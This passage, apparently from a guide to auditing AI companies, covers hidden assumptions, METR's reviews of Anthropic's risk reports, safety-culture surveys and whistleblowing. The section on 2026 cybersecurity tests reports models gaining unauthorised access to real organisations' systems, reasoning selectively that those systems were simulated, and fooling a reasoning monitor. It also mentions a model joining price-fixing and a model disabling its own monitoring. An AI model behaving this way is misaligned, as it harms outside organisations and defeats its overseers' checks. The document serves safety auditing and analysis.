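Later research supports only parts of this. Flowers (1977), in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, found that teams proposed more solutions when their leader encouraged discussion, but that cohesion made no difference. Tetlock and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, rated historical accounts of decisions that Janis had discussed. They found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and outside threat did not. Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making*, pooled earlier experiments and found that cohesion could harm decisions if it came from members liking each other, but tended to help if it came from commitment to the task. Kramer (1998),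 in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, disputed even Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, using records released after Janis wrote to argue that political calculation explained Kennedy's choice better than groupthink did.

The better-supported warning signs that a safety team has blind spots are procedural, and many can be found in records. An auditor can check whether the leader spoke first, whether anyone wrote down an alternative, and whether the group heard from someone with no stake in the release. Friendship among members or strong belief in the company's mission doesn't show that a team has blind spots.

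### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Groupthink concerns how a group makes a decision, but people can also stop noticing an assumption over several years, through many decisions that each looked careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

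The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber rings sealed the joints between them. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. There was also a second ring behind the first, so they accepted the damage as a tolerable risk and kept flying. They analysed damage on later flights in the same way. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and they came to expect the damage.

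Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people grow so used to a departure from the original standard that they no longer see it as one. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, which included a formal procedure for accepting known risks. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

On the evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The evidence looked weak because the engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred in warm weather too. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four launches below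 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody had compared them before the launch.

Vaughan's account is detailed, but it covers one organisation that people studied because it failed. Engineers constantly accept small anomalies, and most of the time no harm follows. An auditor who treated every accepted anomaly as a warning of another Challenger disaster would be wrong far more often than right. An auditor can learn more by asking whether the company has changed its standard since the anomaly first appeared and, if so, whether it did so because of new tests or only because nothing bad had happened yet.

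### A procedure for finding assumptions

An auditor can look for hidden assumptions in five steps:

1. Take one safety claim in the company's own words.
2. List everything that must be true for the claim to hold.
3. Ask who last checked each item, when, and how.
4. Put the same list to other companies and compare their answers.
5. Test the items on which the answers differ.

Suppose Company A claims that no customer can get help with a biological weapon from its model, because a filter blocks dangerous answers. The auditor might draw up this list:

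| What must be true | Last check at Company A | Company B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The filter recognises dangerous requests in every major language | Outside experts, last month | Also tested by outside experts |
| The filter covers every route to the model | Engineers, at launch 14 months ago | Found two uncovered routes this spring and closed them |
| Users whom the filter blocks can't simply open new accounts and keep trying | Nobody can name a check | Links related accounts and reviews them weekly |
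| Staff can't switch the filter off without leaving a record | Security team, six months ago | Same |

The auditor should test the second row first. Company B's experience shows that careful engineers can leave a route uncovered, though it doesn't prove that Company A has done so, since their systems differ. The auditor could send a harmless marked request along each of Company A's routes and see whether the filter reacts. The third row should come next, because Company B takes action there while Company A has only a belief.

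The second step is the hardest. The auditor can go through the argument sentence by sentence and ask whether the conclusion would still hold if that sentence were false. New employees and contractors can help, because they still remember what surprised them when they arrived. Since the list could be endless, the auditor should keep only the assumptions that would overturn the claim if they were false.

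For the third step, a good answer includes a name, a date and a method. "The other team handles that" is a warning sign. If both teams say it, the auditor has found an important gap before running any test.

### Anthropic's argument that its model could not automate research

METR did something close to the first three steps when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that AI doing research by itself could advance dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than people can control it.

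Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, the field its staff understand best, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

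METR rated the argument claim by claim and found several premises that carried more weight than Anthropic's evidence could support:

| Premise | Anthropic's support | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher | Mainly the staff survey | True, but the survey gives little evidence of it |
| If AI can't fully automate research, the risk is low | No separate argument | Uncertain: AI could carry out all the research while people only choose its direction, and progress could still speed up enormously |
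| AI research will become automated before other dangerous fields | Called an "early proxy", without an argument | Probably true, but Anthropic should argue for it |
| Staff can judge what the model could do | Follow-up talks with some respondents | Doubtful, especially for staff who had used the model little |

The most reassuring answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have ticked it. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards lower estimates. It also had reason to doubt how well people judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers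 believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Five of the 16 respondents at first gave answers that implied more risk than the others' did. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it received only summaries. But Anthropic followed up only with these five, and some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, in the opposite direction. A fair follow-up would have included them.

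Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was expected to correct the statement, so METR wrote two versions of its review, one for the report as it stood on April 27 and one for the report with the correction.

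METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Public use is fair evidence about a model already released, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release one. The absence of bad reports is also weaker evidence than METR's tests, for the same reason that a shuttle's safe return was weak evidence of its safety.

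METR did not apply the same list to other companies, but anyone could have done so for the second premise. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. By that standard, a large speed-up is dangerous even while people still do much of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic thus gave different answers to the same question, and Anthropic gave no argument for its answer in its report. Under the fifth step of the procedure, this was the item to test.

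### The August report and an early-warning threshold

Besides changing the survey result, Anthropic updated its threshold for the automation of AI research, which its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists in its contents among the changes since the previous report. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking the possibility that AI was speeding up its research, and Anthropic now estimated by how much. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, though Anthropic was revising its whole policy in those months.

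In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report to METR, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR used figures from that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

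Nobody had to lie for this to happen, since Anthropic's public sentence is true if its central estimate is right. But Anthropic treats an estimate just below a threshold as a reason to say the threshold has not been crossed, which makes little sense for an early warning. A smoke alarm that sounded only when a fire was more likely than not would be inadequate. Before any results arrive, an auditor should ask every company how likely a crossing must be for the company to act as if it has happened.

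In a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR's estimate fell when it included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

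METR saw two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the index may not measure every company's models the same way. The figure of 1.9 therefore depends on the index having measured Anthropic's models equally well throughout, an assumption that is hard to notice in Anthropic's data alone. If the older models are still available, an auditor could test this by rerunning them with the same effort as the new ones.

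### When test environments reached the real world

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its own hacking tests and began searching the records of past ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

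The tests seem to have rested on a common assumption that whatever a model does inside a test environment stays there. This was fairly safe to assume when Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025, with 40 small exercises and a much weaker model. The targets were fictional, so the tests seemed to need less protection than systems holding real data. Testers also switched off some safeguards on purpose. By 2026 a single run could last between 10 and 34 hours, and a mistake about the environment could do far more harm than a year earlier.

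Asking Anthropic who had last checked its test environments would have been revealing. The company told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. For months, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

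Even the first search relied on an unchecked assumption that it covered every run that could have had internet access. It had missed a batch of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Gathering records for METR to examine led Anthropic to discover the missing batch in August, before METR had begun its investigation. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

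### What Anthropic first believed about its own models

Anthropic's July account also took the models' reasoning largely at face value. The models had often written that the systems around them were simulated, and Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company also told Congress that misconfiguration was the best explanation and later retreated from that position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

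In September Anthropic withdrew the July claim in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought its models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The new view came from experiments on the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the run from various points and edited what the model saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the run, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The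 contrast resembles the difference between an insider and an outsider, although an experiment on a language model is not evidence about how people think.

The same misplaced trust affected one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. In a trial on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Another monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

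Vaughan's account of Challenger also applies here. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours. In one business exercise, a model called price-fixing unethical but then found reasons to join in. Anthropic described these anomalies openly in earlier system cards and released the models, but did not foresee how severe the consequences could become. The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic's tests suggest that biased reasoning has generally become less common with each released model. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

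### Why comparison would have missed it

An auditor who visited OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 and followed the five steps would have listed "the model can't reach real systems during a hacking test" among the things that must be true. Both companies would probably have said, wrongly, that this was true of their own tests. Because their answers matched, the auditor would have moved on to an item on which they differed.

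The two companies would have been wrong for different reasons. OpenAI had built an isolated environment that failed to contain its models, while Anthropic's environment had an open connection that nobody knew about. A more detailed questionnaire, with a question about how each company knew its tests were sealed, might have uncovered Anthropic's problem. It would have been less likely to uncover OpenAI's, because OpenAI could have described real barriers.

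Comparing companies reveals assumptions that some have dropped and others still hold. When every company holds the same assumption, their agreement looks like confirmation, and a ranking would give them all top scores. Companies are especially likely to share an assumption if they hire from the same small group of specialists, read the same research or buy tests from the same supplier. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests from one supplier. If such a supplier worked for several companies, one misunderstanding could produce the same false answer at each.

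An auditor can reduce this weakness by adding a rule to the fifth step that requires testing a few items on which everyone agrees, starting with those that would do the most harm if false and that nobody has checked recently. The item about test environments would have ranked high on both counts. Checking it is ordinary engineering work. Someone confirms from inside the environment that it has no outside connection, and repeats this whenever the set-up changes. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already test their containment regularly, so anyone who looked outside the AI industry could have found the idea.

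A closed connection would not have removed every danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after being deliberately given internet access for a test. The testers knew about the connection, so any mistaken assumption must have been about how the model would behave or how well they could contain it. Even a government body with no product to sell could misjudge the risks of a test.

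The companies found the shared assumption because one of them had an accident and told the others. Anthropic identified its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, having seen no reason to look in the months before. In September, METR's president discussed the Hugging Face incident alongside industry-wide patterns in testimony to the US Senate (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Prompt disclosure of accidents and near-misses can reveal shared assumptions that comparison misses, but only after something has gone wrong somewhere.

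### Whether insiders are better judges

A company's staff know its systems far better than any outsider. An outsider may waste weeks on questions that the engineers settled long ago, or raise an alarm about a problem that can't occur. This is a real drawback of outside review, and METR's reviews depended on insiders throughout. Anthropic supplied the survey questions and its internal measurements, and answered METR's queries.

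But people who know a system in detail may still not question the assumptions behind it. Anthropic's staff knew everything they needed to find the connected test machines, but they had no reason to doubt that the machines were sealed. Once they had a reason to search, they found the first three incidents in a day. In the February survey, Anthropic's staff also knew much more about Opus 4.6 than METR did, but it was METR that asked whether "less than 50%" could support a conclusion of "very low".

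Outsiders also lack important knowledge. METR did not investigate in depth whether AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It could see that the premise needed an argument but could not supply one. An auditing team that wants to test such a premise needs specialists from those fields, including some from outside AI companies.

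Some insiders do question assumptions. Thiokol's engineers argued against the Challenger launch, and five of Anthropic's 16 respondents at first gave an answer the company did not expect. An auditor should look for these people early and speak to them without their managers present. They have detailed knowledge as well as doubts, and may already know which assumption to test.

The auditor can then divide the work by what each side does well. The outsider names a premise and asks what result would disprove it. The insiders design the test, since they know where the system is likely to break, and the outsider watches them run it. If the insiders can't think of any result that would change their minds, the auditor should record the premise as untested, however confident they are.

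## Comparing safety culture between companies

Insiders who doubt an assumption can help an auditor only if they feel free to speak. That depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people treat risk in practice. Culture is hard to document. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies mainly on public evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and it acknowledges that this may undervalue safety culture.

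### What an auditor looks for

An auditor wants to know whether people raise concerns, what happens to those concerns, who can delay a release, and whether staff follow the written policy.

An auditor can answer the first two questions most easily by following a sample of concerns from start to finish. Suppose a tester at Company A writes on a Monday that a model switched off its own monitoring in one of 50 runs. The auditor finds the message and asks who read it, whether anyone repeated the test, who decided what to do, and whether the tester got an answer. If the company released the model on Thursday and nobody opened the message until the following week, Company A's reporting channel could not have affected the release.

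Formal authority to delay a release may mean little if somebody else can cancel the delay. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. An auditor should also ask each company who requested its last three delays, how long each lasted, and how those people's careers have gone since. A company that has delayed nothing in two years may have had no reason to, or its staff may not dare to ask. To help tell which, the auditor can look for releases that went ahead despite a late or worrying test result.

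An auditor comparing practice with policy should start from the written rule, not from what staff call normal. People can get used to departures from a rule, as NASA's engineers did with the shuttle's damaged seals, and then not think to mention them.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it is good for | How it can mislead | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Finding out how common a view is, including among people who would never volunteer for an interview | Staff who fear that managers will identify them give safe answers or none; people who have left are missing | An outside firm holds the answers and publishes the response rate |
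| Interviews | Learning why people acted as they did | The company may choose the speakers, and one vivid story may be unusual | The auditor draws names at random and includes former staff |
| Decision records | Fixing dates, names and the order of events | People who expect an audit write with the auditor in mind and argue by phone | Compare the records with test logs and calendars |
| Observed behaviour | Seeing what people do when safety costs time or money | People take more care while someone is watching, and one well-publicised delay may be an exception | Attend meetings at short notice and examine past releases |

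The four kinds of evidence are most useful together. If 90% of Company B's staff say they can raise concerns freely but its records show no concerns raised in the past year, at least one of these sources is misleading, and the auditor can ask about the discrepancy during interviews.

A survey result can also depend on the people who didn't answer. The Future of Life Institute's description of good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 60 reply, and 48 of those agree. The company can report 80% agreement and meet the threshold. But the true figure could be anywhere from 48%, if all 40 who didn't reply disagree, to 88%, if they all agree. The people most afraid of reprisals have the strongest reason not to reply, so the auditor should publish the whole range.

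The benchmark is still an aspiration. The institute's record of the reporting culture at each of the nine companies lists no staff survey of this kind.

### Whether culture surveys predict accidents

Nuclear power, aviation and health care have used safety culture surveys for decades. Serious accidents in these industries are usually too rare to compare with survey scores, so researchers often use substitutes such as unplanned shutdowns, minor injuries or errors that staff report. A link between survey scores and one of these substitutes is weaker evidence than a link with disasters would be, because disasters may have different causes.

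Staff who fill in a safety survey after an accident may give low scores because of it. Beus and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled studies from many workplaces and found that injuries predicted survey scores better than survey scores predicted injuries. For an auditor, a low score may therefore be better evidence of past accidents than of future ones.

Higher reported error rates can even reflect a better safety culture. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in hospital units and found higher detected error rates in units with better leadership and teamwork. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report mistakes. A comparison based only on error counts would have made the better-led units look less safe.

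There are too few AI companies for anyone to tell from their accidents whether culture survey scores predict disasters. Suppose five companies with a poor culture each have a 2% chance of a disaster every year, and five with a good culture each have a 1% chance. After ten years, the five with a poor culture still have a more than one-in-three chance of having had no disaster. An auditor should therefore use a culture survey to decide where to look, and should not present the score as a forecast.

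### When both companies score 4 out of 5

Suppose staff at Companies A and B both rate their freedom to raise concerns at 4 out of 5. The two groups may not mean the same thing by a 4. Someone whose last employer ignored every complaint may give a 4 to a manager who only answers emails, while someone used to open argument may give the same manager a 2.

King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a correction. Each person also uses the same scale to rate a short description of a fictional case, called an anchoring vignette. Everyone reads the same description, so if two groups rate it differently, the difference should come from how they use the scale. For an AI company, the vignette might read:

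*Maya finds that her team skipped a safety test. Her manager thanks her, replies two days later, and asks her to raise it again after the launch.*

| | Own workplace | Maya's workplace | Own workplace compared with Maya's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 2 | Above |
| Company B | 4 | 4 | Level |

Company A's staff think their own workplace is better than Maya's, while Company B's staff think theirs is about the same. Company A therefore ranks higher, although the original scores were equal. The auditor can't tell by how much, because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 3 to 4, and so shouldn't subtract the ratings and report that Company A is two points better.

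With one vignette, a person can only place their own workplace below, level with or above the one described. Three vignettes that run from a bad workplace to a good one give seven positions, because a person can place their workplace level with any of the three, between two of them, or beyond either end. The auditor could then distinguish between two companies that both come out above Maya's. The auditor should compare positions person by person before averaging, because a company can average 4 even when a minority of its staff are frightened.

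King and colleagues tried the method on surveys in China and Mexico that asked people how much say they had in government. Before the correction, Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did. The correction reversed that order.

The method assumes that people understand the vignette in the same way and that they judge it by the same standard they apply to themselves. The first assumption could fail if one company launches products every week and another twice a year, because "after the launch" would mean very different delays. The auditor can fix this by giving dates in the vignette.

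The second assumption is harder to protect. Suppose Company A's staff believe that managers can trace their answers. They can safely give Maya's employer a 2, but they give their own employer a 4 out of caution. The correction would then rank Company A above Company B because Company A's staff are afraid. Vignettes correct for differences in how people use a scale, not for dishonest answers, so the survey still has to be anonymous and staff have to believe that it is.

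### What is known about whistleblowing

Lacking staff surveys, outsiders have mostly studied whistleblowing policies, the rules under which employees can report wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute scored the nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company forbids retaliation. It also collected public reports of disputes up to June 2026.

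| Company | Full policy public? | Score | Disputes and related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | No known cases since mid-2025; renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024 |
| Google | No, but its code of conduct covers reporting | 5.6 | Several claims of retaliation, which Google disputes or had not answered; a judge dismissed one |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Resignations over safety and a 2024 dispute about non-disparagement clauses; fired an executive who had opposed an erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
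| Meta | Only in part | 4.7 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | Staff leaked plans to train a model on recordings of employees' faces |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, but its code of ethics covers reporting | 0.5 | Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly reported a sexual assault |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | None found |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | None found |
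| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | None found |

The Future of Life Institute gave no points where it had no information, so an unpublished policy scored the same as an absent one. In its answers to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic ticked "Non-public policy exists" and said it expected to share more soon, and it has since published a policy. An auditor who had recorded the policy as absent in 2025 would have been wrong, and would then have mistaken publication for a change in how Anthropic treated its staff.

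Companies with similar total scores can also differ widely on individual measures. Anthropic got full marks and OpenAI got none for a channel that lets an anonymous reporter and the investigators write to each other. The scores were reversed for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. An engineer who fears exposure would prefer Anthropic's rules, while one who finds an urgent fault a month before a launch might prefer OpenAI's.

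The scores provide almost no information about whether staff use these policies or what happens when they do. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, for example by tracking the outcomes of reports, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of those who reported. They also scored zero for checking whether someone who reported a concern suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation. Companies can feasibly publish such information, and the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are highly transparent about their systems, including through annual statistics.

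Meta's policy suggests a better safety culture than its conduct does. The institute considers the policy reasonable, but an emergency arbitration ruling forbids the former director to promote her memoir or disparage the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. A Meta engineer deciding whether to speak up has probably heard about that case but may never have read the policy.

Other disputes have little to do with AI safety. The claim against Google that the judge dismissed came from a sales employee who had reported a manager for making sexual boasts to clients. The case might show something about how Google handles complaints in general, but an auditor can't learn from it whether a researcher there could delay a model. An auditor should count disputes about AI risk separately and divide them by the number of staff, since a bigger company will have more disputes of every kind.

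New laws should give auditors better evidence. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. The developer must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and any action taken. Illinois's SB 315 contains a similar requirement. These updates would leave dated records, so an auditor could ask two companies for the same sample and compare how long each took to act. The European Code of Practice is less demanding. It gives annual reminders of the whistleblower policy as one example of a healthy risk culture, and a company could send those without acting on any report.

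### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after working there and at OpenAI for about three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that Coxon criticized the companies' safety work as unable to withstand the pressure to compete, not as fake. Coxon also complained that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

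Coxon, who had spent only four months at Anthropic, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". An auditor should therefore treat his resignation as a forecast from someone with recent inside knowledge, not as evidence that Anthropic had already broken a rule. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. An auditor could test this claim about culture by checking how often release decisions mention competitors and whether anyone verified the claims made about them.

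Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately to requests for comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two of its current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger, giving his own view rather than the company's, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

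David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called that culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his main argument that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

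David Robinson, who led safety at OpenAI, described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people sprinting from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and planning slow enough that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In an interview with Business Insider, summarised in IT之家's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), he said that OpenAI kept warning about dangerous models and then trained and deployed them anyway.

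*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The article notes that OpenAI had shelved an Astra launch that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests.

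The reply lists technical measures, while Robinson complained about pace and care, so both could be right. The shelved launch is better evidence, because OpenAI gives something up by delaying. It may mean that the company's tests can stop a release, as an auditor would hope. It may also mean that the company brought a model close to launch before discovering that it was unsafe, which would fit Robinson's account of a sprint. Decision records could help an auditor separate these explanations by showing when the failing result arrived, how soon the company stopped the launch, and whether anyone argued for going ahead.

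Jan Leike made this charge against OpenAI before Robinson did. Leike, who had led a safety team there, left in 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Similar complaints from people who left two years apart are stronger evidence than either alone, though Robinson would have known what Leike had said.

### Why resignations and leaks mislead

People who resign in public are a small and unusual part of a company's staff. Most people who leave say nothing, and many who are worried stay because they need the salary, hope to improve things from inside, or expect nobody to listen. But a survey of current staff leaves out anyone whose worries drove them away.

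Money affects who leaves and when. Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and become fully his. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving and had presumably received their shares. A wave of departures may result from a vesting date as easily as from a decline in safety.

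Suppose 40 people at Company A and 120 at Company B think their employer is taking unacceptable risks. Company A lets former staff speak freely, and one in ten of its worried employees resigns and says why. At Company B, where critics could lose their shares, only one in sixty does. The public hears four critics from Company A and two from Company B, although Company B has three times as many worried employees.

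Public criticism from current employees also makes safety cultures harder to compare. Hubinger's post is worrying evidence about Anthropic's readiness for superintelligence, but it also suggests that a senior employee there can publicly contradict the company's reassuring image. According to IT之家, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for government regulation to slow AI development. An auditor should score what such employees say about the risk separately from their freedom to say it. If Anthropic loses marks for the post as well as for the problem it describes, its managers have a reason to discourage employees from publishing similar criticism.

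Leaks are even harder to interpret, because companies also have legitimate secrets. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and notes that no link to Robinson's departure has been reported. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was enforcing an ordinary security rule or punishing dissent. Either way, the researchers' colleagues may have become more cautious about speaking to outsiders, including auditors.

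Few leaks can mean that a company solves its problems internally or that its employees are afraid to speak out. The Future of Life Institute counts few leaks as a sign of good culture, on the theory that problems are being solved internally. It found no public record of retaliation, leaks or disputes over secrecy agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but it notes that China, where the first two are based, has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. The auditor should therefore record "no evidence" for these companies rather than "no problem".

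To get a fairer sample, an auditor can ask every company for a list of everyone who left a safety-related job in the past two years, including those who left quietly. Each company would also have to release its former staff in writing from any agreement that might stop them from answering the auditor's questions. The auditor then contacts a random selection from each list and asks everyone the same questions. The auditor can add any company's refusal to the published list of declined requests.

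Counts of concerns raised inside a company need the same care as incident logs, because a high count may only mean that staff are willing to speak up. The auditor should also publish how many concerns each company investigated, how long the investigations took, and how many concerns led to a change. Giving testers at both companies the same realistic fault to find, and counting how many report it, would help show which company's staff are more willing to speak up.

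## How auditors lose their outside perspective

An outside auditor can gradually come to see a company as its own staff do. The auditor may grow too familiar with the managers, depend on the company for fees, or need its goodwill to get any access. AI auditing is too new to have produced much evidence on these dangers, so most of the evidence comes from factories, industrial plants and banks.

### Familiarity

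Many international companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines whether an audit team reports fewer violations when one of its members has audited the factory before. It analyses nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all carried out by one large auditing firm.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier visits, because factories fix some of the problems that auditors find. On average, auditors reported 2.8 fewer violations in a factory's fourth audit than in its first. Teams with a returning member reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 against an average of 6.5. The auditing firm assigned people mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have sent returning auditors to the factories with the fewest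 problems.

Returning auditors may look where they looked last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers. The study can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show how many violations each factory had, so a returning auditor who sensibly ignored a trivial fault would look the same as one who missed a serious one. The effect is also small. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two more courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. An AI company's auditors shouldn't be replaced with untrained people just to get a fresh view.

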